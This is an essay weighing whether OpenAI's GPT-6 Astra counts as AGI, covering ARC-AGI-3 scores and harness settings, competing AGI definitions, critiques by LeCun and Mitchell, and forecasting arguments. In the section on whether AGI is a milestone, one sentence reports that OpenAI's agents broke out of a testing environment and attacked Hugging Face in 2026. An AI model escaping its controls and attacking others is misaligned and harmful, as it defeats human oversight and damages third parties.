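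Brockman said he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, but left others to judge whether Astra qualified. "I think we're there," he told reporters, according to *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (Constantin, 2026). He also called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing", as Siegler notes, and predicted that in a couple of years people would date its creation to about this time, and perhaps to this model. No test result that day could have refuted his claim, because it combined a personal opinion with a forecast of what others would later think.

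When a reporter asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, Brockman replied that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract. Until April 2026, OpenAI's revenue-sharing payments under its deal with Microsoft would have ended when the company reached AGI. The two companies then agreed that the payments would run through 2030 regardless of technical progress, according to the blog Tech Trenches. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) recounts the history of the old terms in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*. By September, Brockman could say "AGI" without affecting payments between the companies, so his statement is weaker evidence than a formal declaration would have been.

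Days earlier, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had called AGI "very poorly defined" and an "irrelevant marketing term" on a podcast, Information Age reports. He thought it was "sort of" here, or at least close, and that declaring its arrival would have no significance. But he also told customers at a preview that Astra would be the first model to invent new things that matter, which he called "a very AGI-like thing", according to Axios' *Sam Altman's sobering siren* (2026).

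Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, agrees that AGI is a marketing term but thinks it still matters to OpenAI, which has to "achieve" it to keep raising money. The company was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time. A financial motive is a good reason to ask what standard Brockman had in mind, though it doesn't make the claim false.

### No stated threshold

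OpenAI does not seem to have tied the claim to any threshold. Its launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, calls the model the world's most intelligent but never calls it AGI, and mentions neither the company's charter nor its five levels. Journalists supplied the definitions. Franzen (2026), in *'Welcome to the AGI era'*, used the charter's wording about outperforming humans at most economically valuable work. Constantin used another OpenAI phrase, systems that are "generally smarter than humans".

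Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, criticises both definitions in Information Age. She argues that the second doesn't specify which humans, tasks or tools it means, and that the charter makes general intelligence depend on what labour markets happen to reward. She concludes that no definition is stable enough to judge Astra against.

That goes a little too far. A system that did worse than people at nearly all paid work would fail the charter's definition under any reading of "most". Results on paid work are therefore the most relevant evidence, and TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the 'AGI Era' Has Arrived* notes that one of OpenAI's benchmarks of economic work was absent from the launch. Astra may have done well on it, but readers had no way to check.

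Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, a major OpenAI partner, posted "AGI has arrived" on 6 September. Gary Marcus replied within hours that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions". Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* argues that Huang's post was closer to marketing than measurement, and that Marcus moved the goalposts by switching from a definition of AGI he had helped write to ten requirements in a bet, several of them closer to superintelligence.

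The complaint about the bet may be fair, but keeping the earlier definition would not show that Astra meets it. That definition comes from Hendrycks and colleagues, and nobody seems to have published a score for Astra. Chen and colleagues, who argued in Nature earlier in the year that LLMs already had general intelligence, at least began by defining it.

### Intelligence as efficient learning

The result Brockman promoted most was on a test called ARC-AGI-3. The test comes from the ARC Prize Foundation, which the AI researcher François Chollet co-founded, and builds on an idea he published in 2019. He argued that intelligence is how efficiently a system learns new skills, and that skill at any particular task is only a product of intelligence.

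Suppose two people learn a new card game, and one plays well after five hands while the other needs five thousand. They end up equally skilled, but the first learned far more efficiently. Developers can make a machine very skilled at a task by training it on enough examples, as they did with Go. Its score at Go is therefore little evidence of how well it would handle a game it wasn't prepared for.

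*ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Most of the other definitions concern what a system can already do. A school-leaver who knows no law meets this standard for that subject because they could learn it in a few years, while a chatbot that can recite case law but never learns a particular firm's filing system does not meet it.

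The foundation's first two tests, ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, used static puzzles. The test-taker saw a few pairs of coloured grids, worked out the rule that turned one into the other, and applied it to a new grid. LLMs did badly until reasoning models arrived, then improved quickly. The foundation suspected that some of the improvement came from training on similar puzzles. In one check, it gave Google's Gemini 3 a puzzle in which numbers stood for colours, without saying which number stood for which colour, and the model's reasoning still used the right colours.

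### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 replaces the puzzles with 135 small video games, of which 25 are public. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and can press a few keys or click on a cell. Nothing explains what the keys do or how to win, so the player has to experiment. The games are turn-based, so quick reactions don't help. They contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols, and rely only on ideas that nearly everyone has, such as that objects persist, things fall and some things chase others.

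*ARC Prize 2025* (2026), which the foundation published before it released the test, describes the test's aim as "easy for humans, hard for AI". Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept only the games that at least two of them completed. The foundation's claim that humans can solve 100 per cent of the games therefore means that some people solved each one, not that a typical person would solve them all.

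The score depends on how many moves a system needs. If a person needs *h* moves to finish a level and the system needs *a*, the system's score for that level is essentially

(*h*/*a*)²

A system that needs twice as many moves as the person earns 25 per cent, and one that needs five times as many earns 4 per cent. The testers stop the run at five times the person's moves. A system that beats the person gets a small bonus. Later levels count for more because they combine what the player learned earlier. In a game with five levels, the last is worth a third of the marks, so a system that gets stuck there can score at most 67 per cent. The total is the average over all the games.

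The human baseline is roughly the median person among those who finished the level. It excludes people who gave up, so matching it is harder than matching an average member of the public.

The scoring also counts only moves, so a system can think for any length of time between them without lowering its score. The foundation recognises that time and computation are resources too, but chose moves because it can count them in the same way for people and machines.

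### From 0.5 to 99.9 per cent

The foundation launched the test in March 2026, when the best of four leading models scored 0.5 per cent. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported scores no higher than that in May. GPT-5.6 scored 7.8 per cent in July, which The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* called scandalous for a system so good at mathematics and programming. The Decoder reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 then scored 30.2 per cent. Astra followed in September.

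| Model | Period in 2026 | Foundation's standard set-up | Developer's own settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.5% | – |
| GPT-5.5 | May | 0.43% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Summer | 7.8% | About 30% (OpenAI's estimate) |
| Claude Opus 5 | Summer | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |

Astra has two scores because it was tested in two set-ups that differ in what the model can remember between moves. Software outside the model, called a harness, sends it the state of the game before each move. In the standard set-up, the model keeps only the notes it writes and loses its hidden working after every move. With OpenAI's settings, the hidden working carries over, and the software condenses a long history so the model can keep using it.

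OpenAI had already tried this on GPT-5.6 Sol in the summer. It reported a score of 38.3 per cent, higher than Opus 5's, although The Decoder notes that this was not in the official test environment. Chollet said that different settings for different companies created a "potential parity issue", which he found acceptable if the companies reported settings and costs clearly.

The launch post's table sets Astra's 99.9 per cent beside 7.8 per cent for Sol and 30.2 per cent for Opus 5, and mentions the harness only in a footnote. A commenter in kibae's Hacker News thread *GPT-6 Astra* pointed out that OpenAI estimated Sol would score around 30 per cent with the same harness. The fair comparisons between Sol and Astra are therefore 7.8 with 62.7 per cent without the harness, or about 30 with 99.9 per cent with it. Both are still very large improvements for a single new model.

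There is a good case that the higher of Astra's scores better reflects its ability. People remember their reasoning from one move to the next, and a player who forgot everything except a few notes would also struggle. OpenAI also says that its settings do not specifically target the test. But ARC Prize writes in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that it believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games in the standard set-up, and Astra fell well short by that measure. The foundation now publishes both kinds of score.

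Astra played efficiently, but it cost far more per game than the human players. The 99.9 per cent run cost $18,817 for 55 unpublished games, or about $340 a game. The foundation paid its human players about $13 for each game they attempted, plus $5 for each one they solved.

### A new ability or a narrow test?

In the spring, the foundation wrote that machines able to adapt very efficiently and produce "paradigm-shifting innovation" were still well out of reach. Astra nearly completed the foundation's test a little over five months after the launch. There is some evidence that the model had gained the ability that the test was meant to expose as missing, and some that the test required less than its makers thought.

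Much of the evidence suggests a real gain. The games used for the 99.9 per cent score were unpublished and deliberately unlike the public ones, so Astra could not simply have memorised solutions. With OpenAI's settings, it needed fewer moves than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average. The foundation had expected that AI would still need far more exploration than people, even when it won.

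In its notes, Astra wrote down each game's objects and rules in a compact code of its own. For example, "retract10 to2" recorded a planned change to one of the mechanisms. In a separate trial with programming tools, it wrote a maze solver for one game, then added programs for fighting and for predicting the guards' patrols. This looks much more like working out how something unfamiliar works than like trying keys at random.

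But Sol's score rose from 7.8 to about 30 per cent when it kept its own working, so the standard set-up had partly measured how well a model copes with forgetting, rather than how well it learns. The foundation had already seen how much a harness can affect scores. On a version of one public game, Opus 4.6 scored zero without a harness and 97.1 per cent with one that researchers had built with a few of the games in mind. On another, it scored zero with or without the harness.

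For the same reason, the foundation disregards scores on the 25 public games. Franzen notes that Nvidia reported 100 per cent on those in August, but a program that replays a person's moves can also get a perfect score.

Targeted training is harder to rule out. According to a comment in a Hacker News discussion with the user intenex, Chollet predicted in February that models would master the test in about a year, and that scores would rise fast if the big companies aimed at it directly. A developer could generate thousands of similar games and train a model on them. No public evidence shows that OpenAI did this with Astra, but its assurance about the settings does not cover the training data.

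Astra's results on other tests improved less evenly. In OpenAI's own table, Astra scored 61.2 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines many tests, against 60.9 for Sol. Three Claude models scored higher. Astra made large gains in some fields, such as scientific computing, where its score on one benchmark rose from 22.4 to 64.6 per cent. If ARC-AGI-3 measured only general learning ability, a jump from 30 to 99.9 per cent should have come with gains on more tests.

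The games also test only a small part of learning. Each one takes most people a few minutes, has fixed rules and a definite end, and requires nothing from the player afterwards. No such game can measure the kind of learning in Legg's example of someone who keeps improving for months in a new job. A model could score 99.9 per cent on the games and still score zero for long-term memory storage in Hendrycks and colleagues' scheme.

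The test's makers took a similar view. They called Astra's result a "material milestone" and the model a step change, but wrote that "we are not claiming that it is AGI". They had said at the launch that a perfect score would not prove AGI, and they now acknowledge that the games are less complex and open-ended than the real world. Their next tests may cover open-ended innovation and AI systems that improve themselves.

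The foundation designs each new test around whatever AI still does badly, so initial scores will keep being low however much AI improves. The 0.5 per cent score in March was therefore a poor guide to how far away AGI was. The 99.9 per cent score in September shows that one important weakness had largely gone, but not how many others remained.

### Work that Astra did less well

OpenAI's launch tables include several tests that are closer to paid work than the games are. On AutomationBench, a test of professional tasks, Astra scored 41.4 per cent, compared with 18.1 per cent for Sol and 31.4 per cent for the best Claude model. It scored 59.3 per cent on Agents' Last Exam, which OpenAI lists under computer use. On a set of computer tasks that took it about 40 minutes each, it scored 72.6 per cent, with credit for partly finished work. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions,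 Astra scored 57.2 per cent and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 65 per cent.

These figures don't show whether Astra meets the charter's definition, because the tables give no human scores for comparison. Astra's 41.4 per cent on AutomationBench would be superhuman if office workers scored 30 per cent, but well below human level if they scored 90. The results don't support the claim that Astra outperforms people at most paid work, and they fit poorly with its near-perfect score on the games.

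Walsh expects the clearest failures to be much simpler. He told Information Age that he would eat his hat if nobody found trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. The search for weaknesses in the second stage of Legg's test would be a way to check such predictions. Brockman welcomed reporters to the AGI era on the day OpenAI began giving Astra to a limited set of organisations, before most people who might have carried out that search could use it.

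## Arguments for and against calling chatbots a milestone

Whether chatbots were a step towards AGI doesn't depend on whether Brockman is right that AGI has arrived. The arguments depend on whether "milestone" means an ability that AGI must have, a technology that AGI develops from, or evidence about when AGI will arrive.

### Does AGI need conversation?

AGI in Shane Legg's sense must be able to converse, since almost everybody can. But it must also be able to count to ten, and nobody would call a counting program a milestone. A required ability is a milestone only if it is hard to build and building it also provides a good part of what AGI needs. Conversation was hard to build, so the dispute is about how much of what AGI needs chatbots also provide.

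The linguist Kyle Mahowald, the cognitive scientist Anna Ivanova and their colleagues distinguished two kinds of linguistic competence in a 2024 paper on LLMs. *Formal* competence is knowledge of a language's rules and patterns, such as knowing that "the keys to the cabinet are here" is correct and "the keys to the cabinet is here" is wrong. *Functional* competence is the ability to use language to get things done, which also takes reasoning, factual knowledge, a grasp of the situation and some understanding of other people. A chatbot that explains in flawless English how to do something physically impossible has formal competence but little functional competence.

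Language and thought are separable in people. After a severe stroke, some people can barely produce or understand a sentence, yet they can still do sums, play chess and work out what somebody else believes. Brain scans also show that the regions that respond strongly to sentences respond very little to arithmetic. Mahowald and colleagues therefore warn against assuming that a system that is good at language must be good at thinking, and against dismissing a model's command of language because the model reasons badly.

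Brown University's *Elephants Don't Write Sonnets* (2026) notes that ChatGPT can write a sonnet on demand, as Turing asked his imaginary machine to do, but argues that this doesn't settle whether it is intelligent. Animals manage without language. An elephant will never write a sonnet, but it can find water in a drought and cooperate with its herd.

These examples show that a mind can be capable without language, but not that an AGI could do without it. An elephant meets none of the usual definitions of AGI, and the chess player who had a stroke probably learned the game from someone who explained the rules. Most paid work involves taking instructions, asking questions and reporting back, so a system that could not communicate in language would struggle to meet the definition of AGI in OpenAI's charter.

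The distinction is a stronger objection to the idea that a system that converses fluently has most of what AGI requires. In 2024 Mahowald and colleagues judged that LLMs' formal competence was close to a person's but their functional competence was patchy. Functional competence has improved a great deal since then, largely because developers trained models specifically to reason. Conversations vary widely in how much of it they require. The small talk in most of Jones and Bergen's Turing tests required little, while advising a family on a disputed will requires a lot. A system that can only make small talk has met a minor requirement for AGI, but one that can talk sensibly about any subject has met a large share of the cognitive requirements.

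Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak suggested testing a machine by sending it into an unfamiliar kitchen to make a cup of coffee. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* uses this test to argue that language alone is not enough for intelligence. A chatbot can explain where people usually keep their mugs but can't open the cupboard to get one. This limitation matters a great deal under Gubrud's definition of AGI, which includes running a mine, but hardly at all under Legg's.

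### Climbing a tree to reach the moon

An ability can be part of AGI even if the systems that first had it can't be developed into AGI. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus complained that AI researchers saw every improvement in their programs, however trivial, as progress along a continuous path to AI. He called this the *first-step fallacy*, a term he borrowed from the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel. Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, repeats a comparison that Dreyfus took from his brother Stuart, an engineer, who likened this reasoning to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon.

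The monkey in Dreyfus's analogy does get a little closer to the moon by climbing a tree, but its method stops working at the top. Robert Goddard's first liquid-fuelled rocket rose only about 12 metres in 1926, lower than many trees, yet the rockets that later carried astronauts to the moon worked on the same principle. Height alone was therefore a poor guide to which method could reach the moon. Dreyfus's argument leaves open whether chatbots are a dead end. Impressive performance isn't enough to rule that out, because we also need to know whether the method keeps working as the task gets harder.

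Mitchell applied the argument to systems that people had described as first steps towards general AI, including Deep Blue, IBM's Watson and GPT-3, a 2020 forerunner of ChatGPT. Like Dreyfus, she thought the obstacle was common sense. She also pointed out that neural networks often learn shortcuts, which give correct answers for the wrong reasons. Her later essay in The Yale Review, *Jagged Intelligence*, describes a network that was very good at telling malignant skin lesions from harmless ones. It was more likely to call a lesion malignant if the picture included a ruler, because rulers often appeared in photographs of malignant lesions.

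In a 2021 forum discussion of *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo replied that GPT-3 did not belong on the same list as Deep Blue. GPT-3 could often do a new task after being given a few examples in its prompt, whereas Deep Blue could not have learned draughts that way. Ngo also said that if chess and Go had turned out to be easy for machines, mathematics and physics might too. Results in 2026 have proved him right about mathematics.

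Mitchell's own 2021 paper also helps the case for chatbots. Mitchell wrote that the hardest things for machines are those that people do without much thought, such as carrying on a conversation or walking down a crowded pavement. ChatGPT appeared about a year and a half later. If Mitchell was right that conversation was one of the hard things, then mastering it was a much bigger advance than winning at chess.

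Her later essay focuses on LLMs' uneven performance. It includes a word problem about someone who picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, for a total of 190. Researchers at Apple found that every model they tested did substantially worse on such problems when they added an irrelevant detail, for instance that five of the kiwis were rather small. Those models are now old, and their successors have solved problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. But performance is still uneven. In Google DeepMind's test of easy questions in November 2026, none of the 18 models got through all the repeats without a mistake. This makes LLMs unreliable, but it doesn't show that their method has reached its limit, because they have so far kept solving harder problems.

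### LeCun's off-ramp

Yann LeCun, who won the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, nevertheless thinks LLMs have a ceiling. OODA Loop reports that, while he was Meta's chief AI scientist, he called them useful but "an off-ramp, a distraction, a dead end" on the path to human-level intelligence. According to Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI*, he said in 2025 that LLMs lacked an understanding of the physical world, lasting memory, real reasoning and planning.

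After leaving Meta, he founded AMI Labs to build an alternative. In a January 2026 interview quoted by the blog New Savanna (2026), he said that LLMs were "not a path to superintelligence or even human-level intelligence". In a lecture that spring, he called the industry's bet on them "complete BS", according to Brown University (2026). By then AMI Labs had raised more than a billion dollars for *world models*, systems that learn from video, sound and other data to predict what will happen after a given action. Such a system could choose an action by comparing the predicted results.

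Part of LeCun's case is that a four-year-old has taken in as much information through sight as the largest LLMs get from all the public text on the internet. Rough figures support this. If a child's optic nerves carry about 2 million bytes a second, they deliver about 115 trillion bytes in 16,000 waking hours. An LLM trained on 30 trillion tokens of about four bytes each gets about 120 trillion bytes. But children who are born blind get none of this visual data and still grow up intelligent, so the quantity cannot be what matters most. They do, however, learn by touching things and moving around, which LLMs cannot do.

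Later results have undermined LeCun's claims about reasoning and planning. In January he said LLMs "absolutely cannot" plan. By the autumn, systems built on them had disproved Erdős's conjecture and solved the Navier–Stokes problem, and it is hard to see how anyone could finish a long proof without planning. He made a narrower argument in Seoul in October, according to 凤凰网's *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026), a Chinese news report. He accepted that LLMs excel at programming and mathematics, which he said involve predictable sequences, but argued that most of the real world is far less predictable than language. However, "predictable" hardly seems to describe a construction that mathematicians had missed for eighty years. A better explanation for the success in mathematics is that a computer can check a proof, which gives developers a reliable signal for training. LeCun's argument still has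 some force, because few things in the physical world can be checked as quickly.

In Seoul, LeCun also observed that a teenager learns to drive with a few hours of practice, while no company has built a Level 5 self-driving car. The comparison is slightly unfair, since the teenager has already spent sixteen years or more watching how things move. But LeCun thinks an LLM lacks what those years teach, and a world model is meant to supply it.

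Even if he is right that text is not enough, LLMs would be a dead end only if later systems kept nothing from them. Engineers could combine a language model with a world model, and LLMs would then be one of several technologies that led to AGI. Something similar has already happened in robotics. In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind took networks trained on text and images from the web and trained them further to control a robot arm. The arm could then follow some instructions that its robot training had not covered.

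### The chatbot and the network beneath it

The link between LLMs and systems that reason and act is much less speculative, because recent reasoning models and agents were developed from LLMs. This contradicts the claim that LLMs led nowhere, though nobody yet knows whether the same line of development leads to AGI. It does not show that reasoning models and agents were developed from chatbots. The Yale Review explains that an LLM trained only to predict text needs additional training to become a conversational agent, and also to write programs or reason through hard mathematics. If these are separate courses of training on the same network, it is more accurate to say that chatbots and reasoning models both developed from LLMs than that reasoning models developed from chatbots.

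Two cases support this view. OpenAI trained a version of GPT-3 on computer code and released it as Codex in 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, so LLMs were writing programs before they were famous for conversation. Then in January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek took a *pretrained* model, one that had learned to predict text but had no separate training in conversation, and applied reinforcement learning to problems with checkable answers. Its score on a difficult American mathematics competition rose from 16 to 71 per cent, so the reasoning came without a chatbot stage. The model sometimes switched languages mid-solution, so DeepSeek added more conventional training before releasing a version for general use.

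Chatbots did contribute to later AI systems. Training in dialogue taught models to follow instructions, which every agent has to do, and even DeepSeek's experiment presented each problem as a user's question to an assistant. ChatGPT also attracted users and the money that paid for later models. Companies rarely disclose enough to show exactly which model was built from which, and some reasoning models may well have started from chatbots. But the available evidence better supports treating the pretrained network, rather than the chatbot, as the ancestor of later models. Most people first used such a network in the form of a chatbot.

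Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig also saw the leading LLMs as the breakthrough. In a 2023 essay, they argued that AGI had arrived with these models because they could deal with almost any topic, perform many kinds of task, work in many languages and learn from instructions in the prompt. Earlier systems did only what their developers had prepared them for. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig compared the models to ENIAC, a computer from 1945 that was slow and awkward to program but is now regarded by historians as the first general-purpose electronic computer. They expect later generations to regard the LLMs of 2023 as the first AGI.

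The comparison with ENIAC is good on one point, since the first example of something can be very poor and still be the first. But there was a mathematical reason to call ENIAC general. With enough time and memory, a machine of that kind can carry out any computation that a modern computer can. Nobody has a similar proof that an LLM with enough text and computing power could do any cognitive task, and LeCun and Mitchell doubt that it could. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* cites the essay that makes the comparison as an example of the confusion caused by so many definitions of AGI. The essay's observation that generality increased suddenly with LLMs holds up much better than the name it uses for that increase. If the increase was the milestone, the pretrained models of about 2020 reached it, and conversation made it visible.

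### How much should good chatbots change a forecast?

Chatbots could be evidence about AGI even if nothing in them survives in later systems. Bayes' rule gives the size of the change. Suppose that in 2015 someone gave a 20 per cent chance to early AGI, meaning AGI before 2035. They also thought that good chatbots would be 80 per cent likely by 2025 if AGI was coming early, and 40 per cent likely if it was not. (All these numbers are invented.)

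Imagine 1,000 possible futures that fit these beliefs. AGI comes early in 200 of them, and 160 of those have good chatbots by 2025. It does not come early in the other 800, and 320 of those have good chatbots. So good chatbots appear in 480 futures altogether, and AGI comes early in 160 of the 480:

0.2 × 0.8 / (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.4) = 0.16 / 0.48 ≈ 33%

Good chatbots should therefore raise this person's estimate from 20 to 33 per cent. If good chatbots had not appeared by 2025, the estimate should have fallen to about 8 per cent, since AGI comes early in only 40 of the 520 futures that lack them. To be consistent, anyone who treats the success of chatbots as evidence for early AGI must accept that their failure would have been evidence against it.

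The result depends on how likely good chatbots were if AGI was still a long way off. The other two numbers stay the same throughout the table.

| Chance of good chatbots if AGI is not early | New estimate for early AGI |
|---|---|
| 8% | 71% |
| 40% | 33% |
| 70% | 22% |
| 80% | 20% |

Turing's readers, who thought a machine could hardly converse on any subject without general intelligence, belong near the top of the table. LeCun belongs near the bottom because he says language has turned out to be easy for machines. He may be right, but he made this judgement after good chatbots had appeared. Anyone who in 2015 put the chance of good chatbots without early AGI at 8 per cent should have changed their estimate a lot when such chatbots appeared, and should be suspicious if chatbots later seem to have been likely all along. They might still have a good reason to revise the 8 per cent figure.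 For example, people thought champion-level chess would require general intelligence until they saw how Deep Blue played it.

People can also easily count the same evidence several times. Suppose someone starts with odds of 1 to 4 for early AGI, then doubles them for chatbots, again for reasoning models and again for agents. The odds are now 2 to 1, or 67 per cent. But all three are built on the same kind of network, so the success of chatbots made the other two less surprising, and those two justify smaller increases.

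AI researchers moved their forecasts earlier at about the time ChatGPT appeared. Sarma and colleagues report that between surveys in 2022 and 2023, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task moved 13 years earlier, and the median for full automation of labour moved 48 years earlier. ChatGPT and GPT-4 both came out between the surveys, so chatbots were probably a large part of the reason. However, the wording of the question alone can shift answers by ten to fifteen years. Sarma and colleagues also point out that no AGI forecasts have resolved, so nobody can check how well calibrated the forecasters are.

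### Metaculus's "weakly general AI"

The forecasting website Metaculus has a long-running question that makes conversation one condition among several. Its author, Anthony (2020), in *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, asks when somebody will announce a single system that can do four things, all of them easy for a typical college graduate:

- **Conversation:** reliably pass a Turing test as demanding as the one for the Loebner silver prize, an award for a chatbot that judges cannot tell from a person in typed conversation.
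- **Common sense:** do well on Winograd schemas, which are puzzles about pronouns. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big", for example, the system has to say what "it" is.
- **Mathematics:** reach the 75th percentile on the maths section of the SAT, an American university entrance exam, from images of the pages and with few past papers in its training data.
- **A video game:** learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* and explore all 24 rooms after the equivalent of less than 100 hours of play.

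The system must also be able to explain what it is doing, which prevents developers from simply combining four programs that each meet a different condition. In 2018, an OpenAI program explored all 24 rooms of the game, but it needed far more than 100 hours of play and could not have discussed the game afterwards.

In February 2026, Ethan Mollick counted three of the four conditions as met, according to Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026). He credited GPT-4.5 with the Turing test, GPT-3 with the Winograd schemas and GPT-4 with the SAT, leaving only the game unmet. But the question requires a single model to meet the conditions, and Mollick combined results from three. Reading the OECD's composite ratings as a description of a single system is the same mistake. It may not matter much here, since newer models can almost certainly do everything that GPT-3 and GPT-4 could.

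The conversation condition is harder to settle. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) argued that it was the hardest of the four conditions because it is the only adversarial one. A good judge, unlike an exam paper, looks for a candidate's weak points. It is debatable whether GPT-4.5's success in five-minute chats counts as "reliably" passing a test worthy of the prize. The prize cannot settle the question because the contest is no longer held. Metaculus' *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal for an AI* (2021) was resolved as "Ambiguous".

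The forecast's median date moved from October 2042 to January 2026 within about a year, The Decoder reported. It then moved back to October 2027 by the autumn of 2025 and to June 2028 in early 2026, according to Metaculus. In the second half of 2026 the question was still open, with a median of 3 September 2027 and a quarter of the probability after November 2029, Metaculus shows. GPT-6 Astra learned the unfamiliar games in ARC-AGI-3 so well that the Atari game no longer looks like a serious obstacle. The delay may have more to do with whether anyone runs all the tests on one system and persuades Metaculus that the results count.

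The same website has a harder question about "general AI", which includes robotics and had a median of November 2030. A third question, on how long after weakly general AI the first superintelligence will come, had a median of 28 months. Adding 28 months to September 2027 gives January 2030, so superintelligence would arrive ten months before general AI. Medians from different questions don't add up exactly, and different people answered the questions. But the mismatch is a reminder that each forecast is about a particular list of conditions, and that meeting the conditions for weakly general AI might not feel like the arrival of AGI to anyone.

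### When the parts work only together

Ben Goertzel, who helped to popularise the term AGI, argues that general intelligence comes from *cognitive synergy*, in which memory, reasoning, perception and other processes help one another when one gets stuck. If he is right, all such partial tests are suspect, because a system with most of the right parts may perform much worse than the proportion of parts would suggest.

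A simple model shows how large the effect could be. Suppose a system has four parts, each with a quality between 0 and 1, and its overall performance is the four qualities multiplied together. When every part is half finished, performance is 0.5⁴, or about 6 per cent. When three parts are perfect and the fourth is at 0.1, performance is 10 per cent, and improving the fourth part to 0.9 raises it to 90 per cent. Most of the visible progress therefore comes at the end. Before then, a specialised program with no prospect of becoming general could easily beat the unfinished AGI on any single test.

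Chatbots might be like the specialised program, doing well on tests of conversation by a method that will never extend to other abilities, or like the system with three good parts, held back mostly by the lack of long-term memory that Hendrycks and colleagues found in GPT-5. In the second case, a single breakthrough could bring a very large jump in ability. Chatbots' current performance is compatible with both possibilities, so it should change a forecast less than it would if abilities added up.

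Goertzel's argument is also hard to test, because a research project with no results could use it to claim to be 90 per cent finished. And the history of LLMs does not fit the argument especially well. LLMs have become useful gradually, and in many subjects at once, long before anyone supplied the missing memory, so the synergy between their parts must be weaker than in the multiplication model, at least for work that can be done in one session.

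### Is AGI itself a milestone?

All these arguments depend on AGI being a definite point that can be reached. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject this premise in *AGI is not a milestone*, an essay published in AI Snake Oil in May 2025. They argue that the atomic bomb was a real milestone for the Manhattan Project because its explosion was impossible to miss and it changed the world immediately. They expect AGI to have no such obvious moment of arrival, because no capability threshold is especially important, and no such immediate effect, because new technologies take decades to spread through an economy.

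They sort definitions of AGI into three groups and find a flaw in each. Some definitions, including the one in OpenAI's charter, are about a system's impact. But whether an AI can outperform a medical researcher depends partly on whether people let it run experiments on patients, and no laboratory test of the AI can reveal that. Others are about what happens inside the system, which is hard to observe. Passing the Turing test, their best-known example of an outward sign, turned out not to guarantee the inner qualities people wanted. The largest group relies on benchmarks, but developers can improve a benchmark score without making a system more useful.

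Vague boundaries can still matter, however. No single day separates childhood from adulthood, but parents and courts need to know roughly when a child becomes an adult. Narayanan and Kapoor's separation of capability from power is also weaker than it was in 2025. They argued that people can choose not to give a capable system the power to act without oversight. But when OpenAI's agents broke out of a testing environment and attacked Hugging Face in 2026, they were capable enough to take that power without anyone choosing to give it to them.

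Their argument is strongest about the economy. If the effects of AI depend mainly on how people adopt it, then the chat window was an important invention because anyone who can type can use it, even if it made the model no more intelligent. Chatbots would then be a milestone in the spread of AI, but not in progress towards AGI.

*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, which LeCun co-wrote, objects to the goal for another reason, arguing that human intelligence isn't general either. Magnus Carlsen may be the best human chess player in history, but an ordinary computer program beats him easily, so people are bad at chess and don't notice because they compare themselves with one another. Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk have replied that the brain can in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. LeCun and his co-authors answer that nobody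 has unlimited time or memory. They would aim instead for systems that quickly learn to exceed people at any important task.

This is partly a disagreement about the word "general", which most people use to mean roughly as general as a person. But the proposed replacement would change how chatbots are judged. If progress is measured by speed of learning, a chatbot that knows a lot but learns nothing lasting from its conversations has made little progress, however well it talks.

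*Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, from June 2026, examines how much the verdict depends on the definition of AGI. It uses six approaches and evidence from 2024 and 2025 to judge the claim that generative AI systems are already AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult at many cognitive tasks.

| What the approach counts | Example | Has AGI arrived? |
|---|---|---|
| Performance on tasks | "Better than people at many tasks" | Yes, if the chosen tasks are broad enough |
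| Replacement of paid work | OpenAI's charter | Undecided without evidence about jobs |
| Position on a scale | Google DeepMind's levels | No, only "Emerging" |
| A profile of mental abilities | Hendrycks and colleagues' ten domains | No, because of gaps such as long-term memory |
| Efficiency of learning | The ARC-AGI tests | No, since the best competition entry scored 24% |
| Nothing, because the term has no neutral meaning | Critics of AGI as a concept | No yes-or-no answer |

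Much of the claim's appeal comes from mixing two of these approaches. It uses the same "well-educated adult" as Hendrycks and colleagues' definition, but drops the requirement that the system match this adult in every domain. A system that outperformed a doctor at reading X-rays and a lawyer at drafting contracts, but forgot every patient and client overnight, would meet the claim's standard but not the definition's.

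The paper, known as DAF-AGI after its framework, also grades the approaches themselves on five criteria: whether each can become an agreed test, requires breadth, is clear about autonomy, specifies whom to compare the system with, and keeps a stable meaning over time. None gets the top grade on all five. Task performance, the only approach that can give a yes answer, gets the lowest grade on four, largely because whoever makes the claim can choose the tasks after seeing what the system does well.

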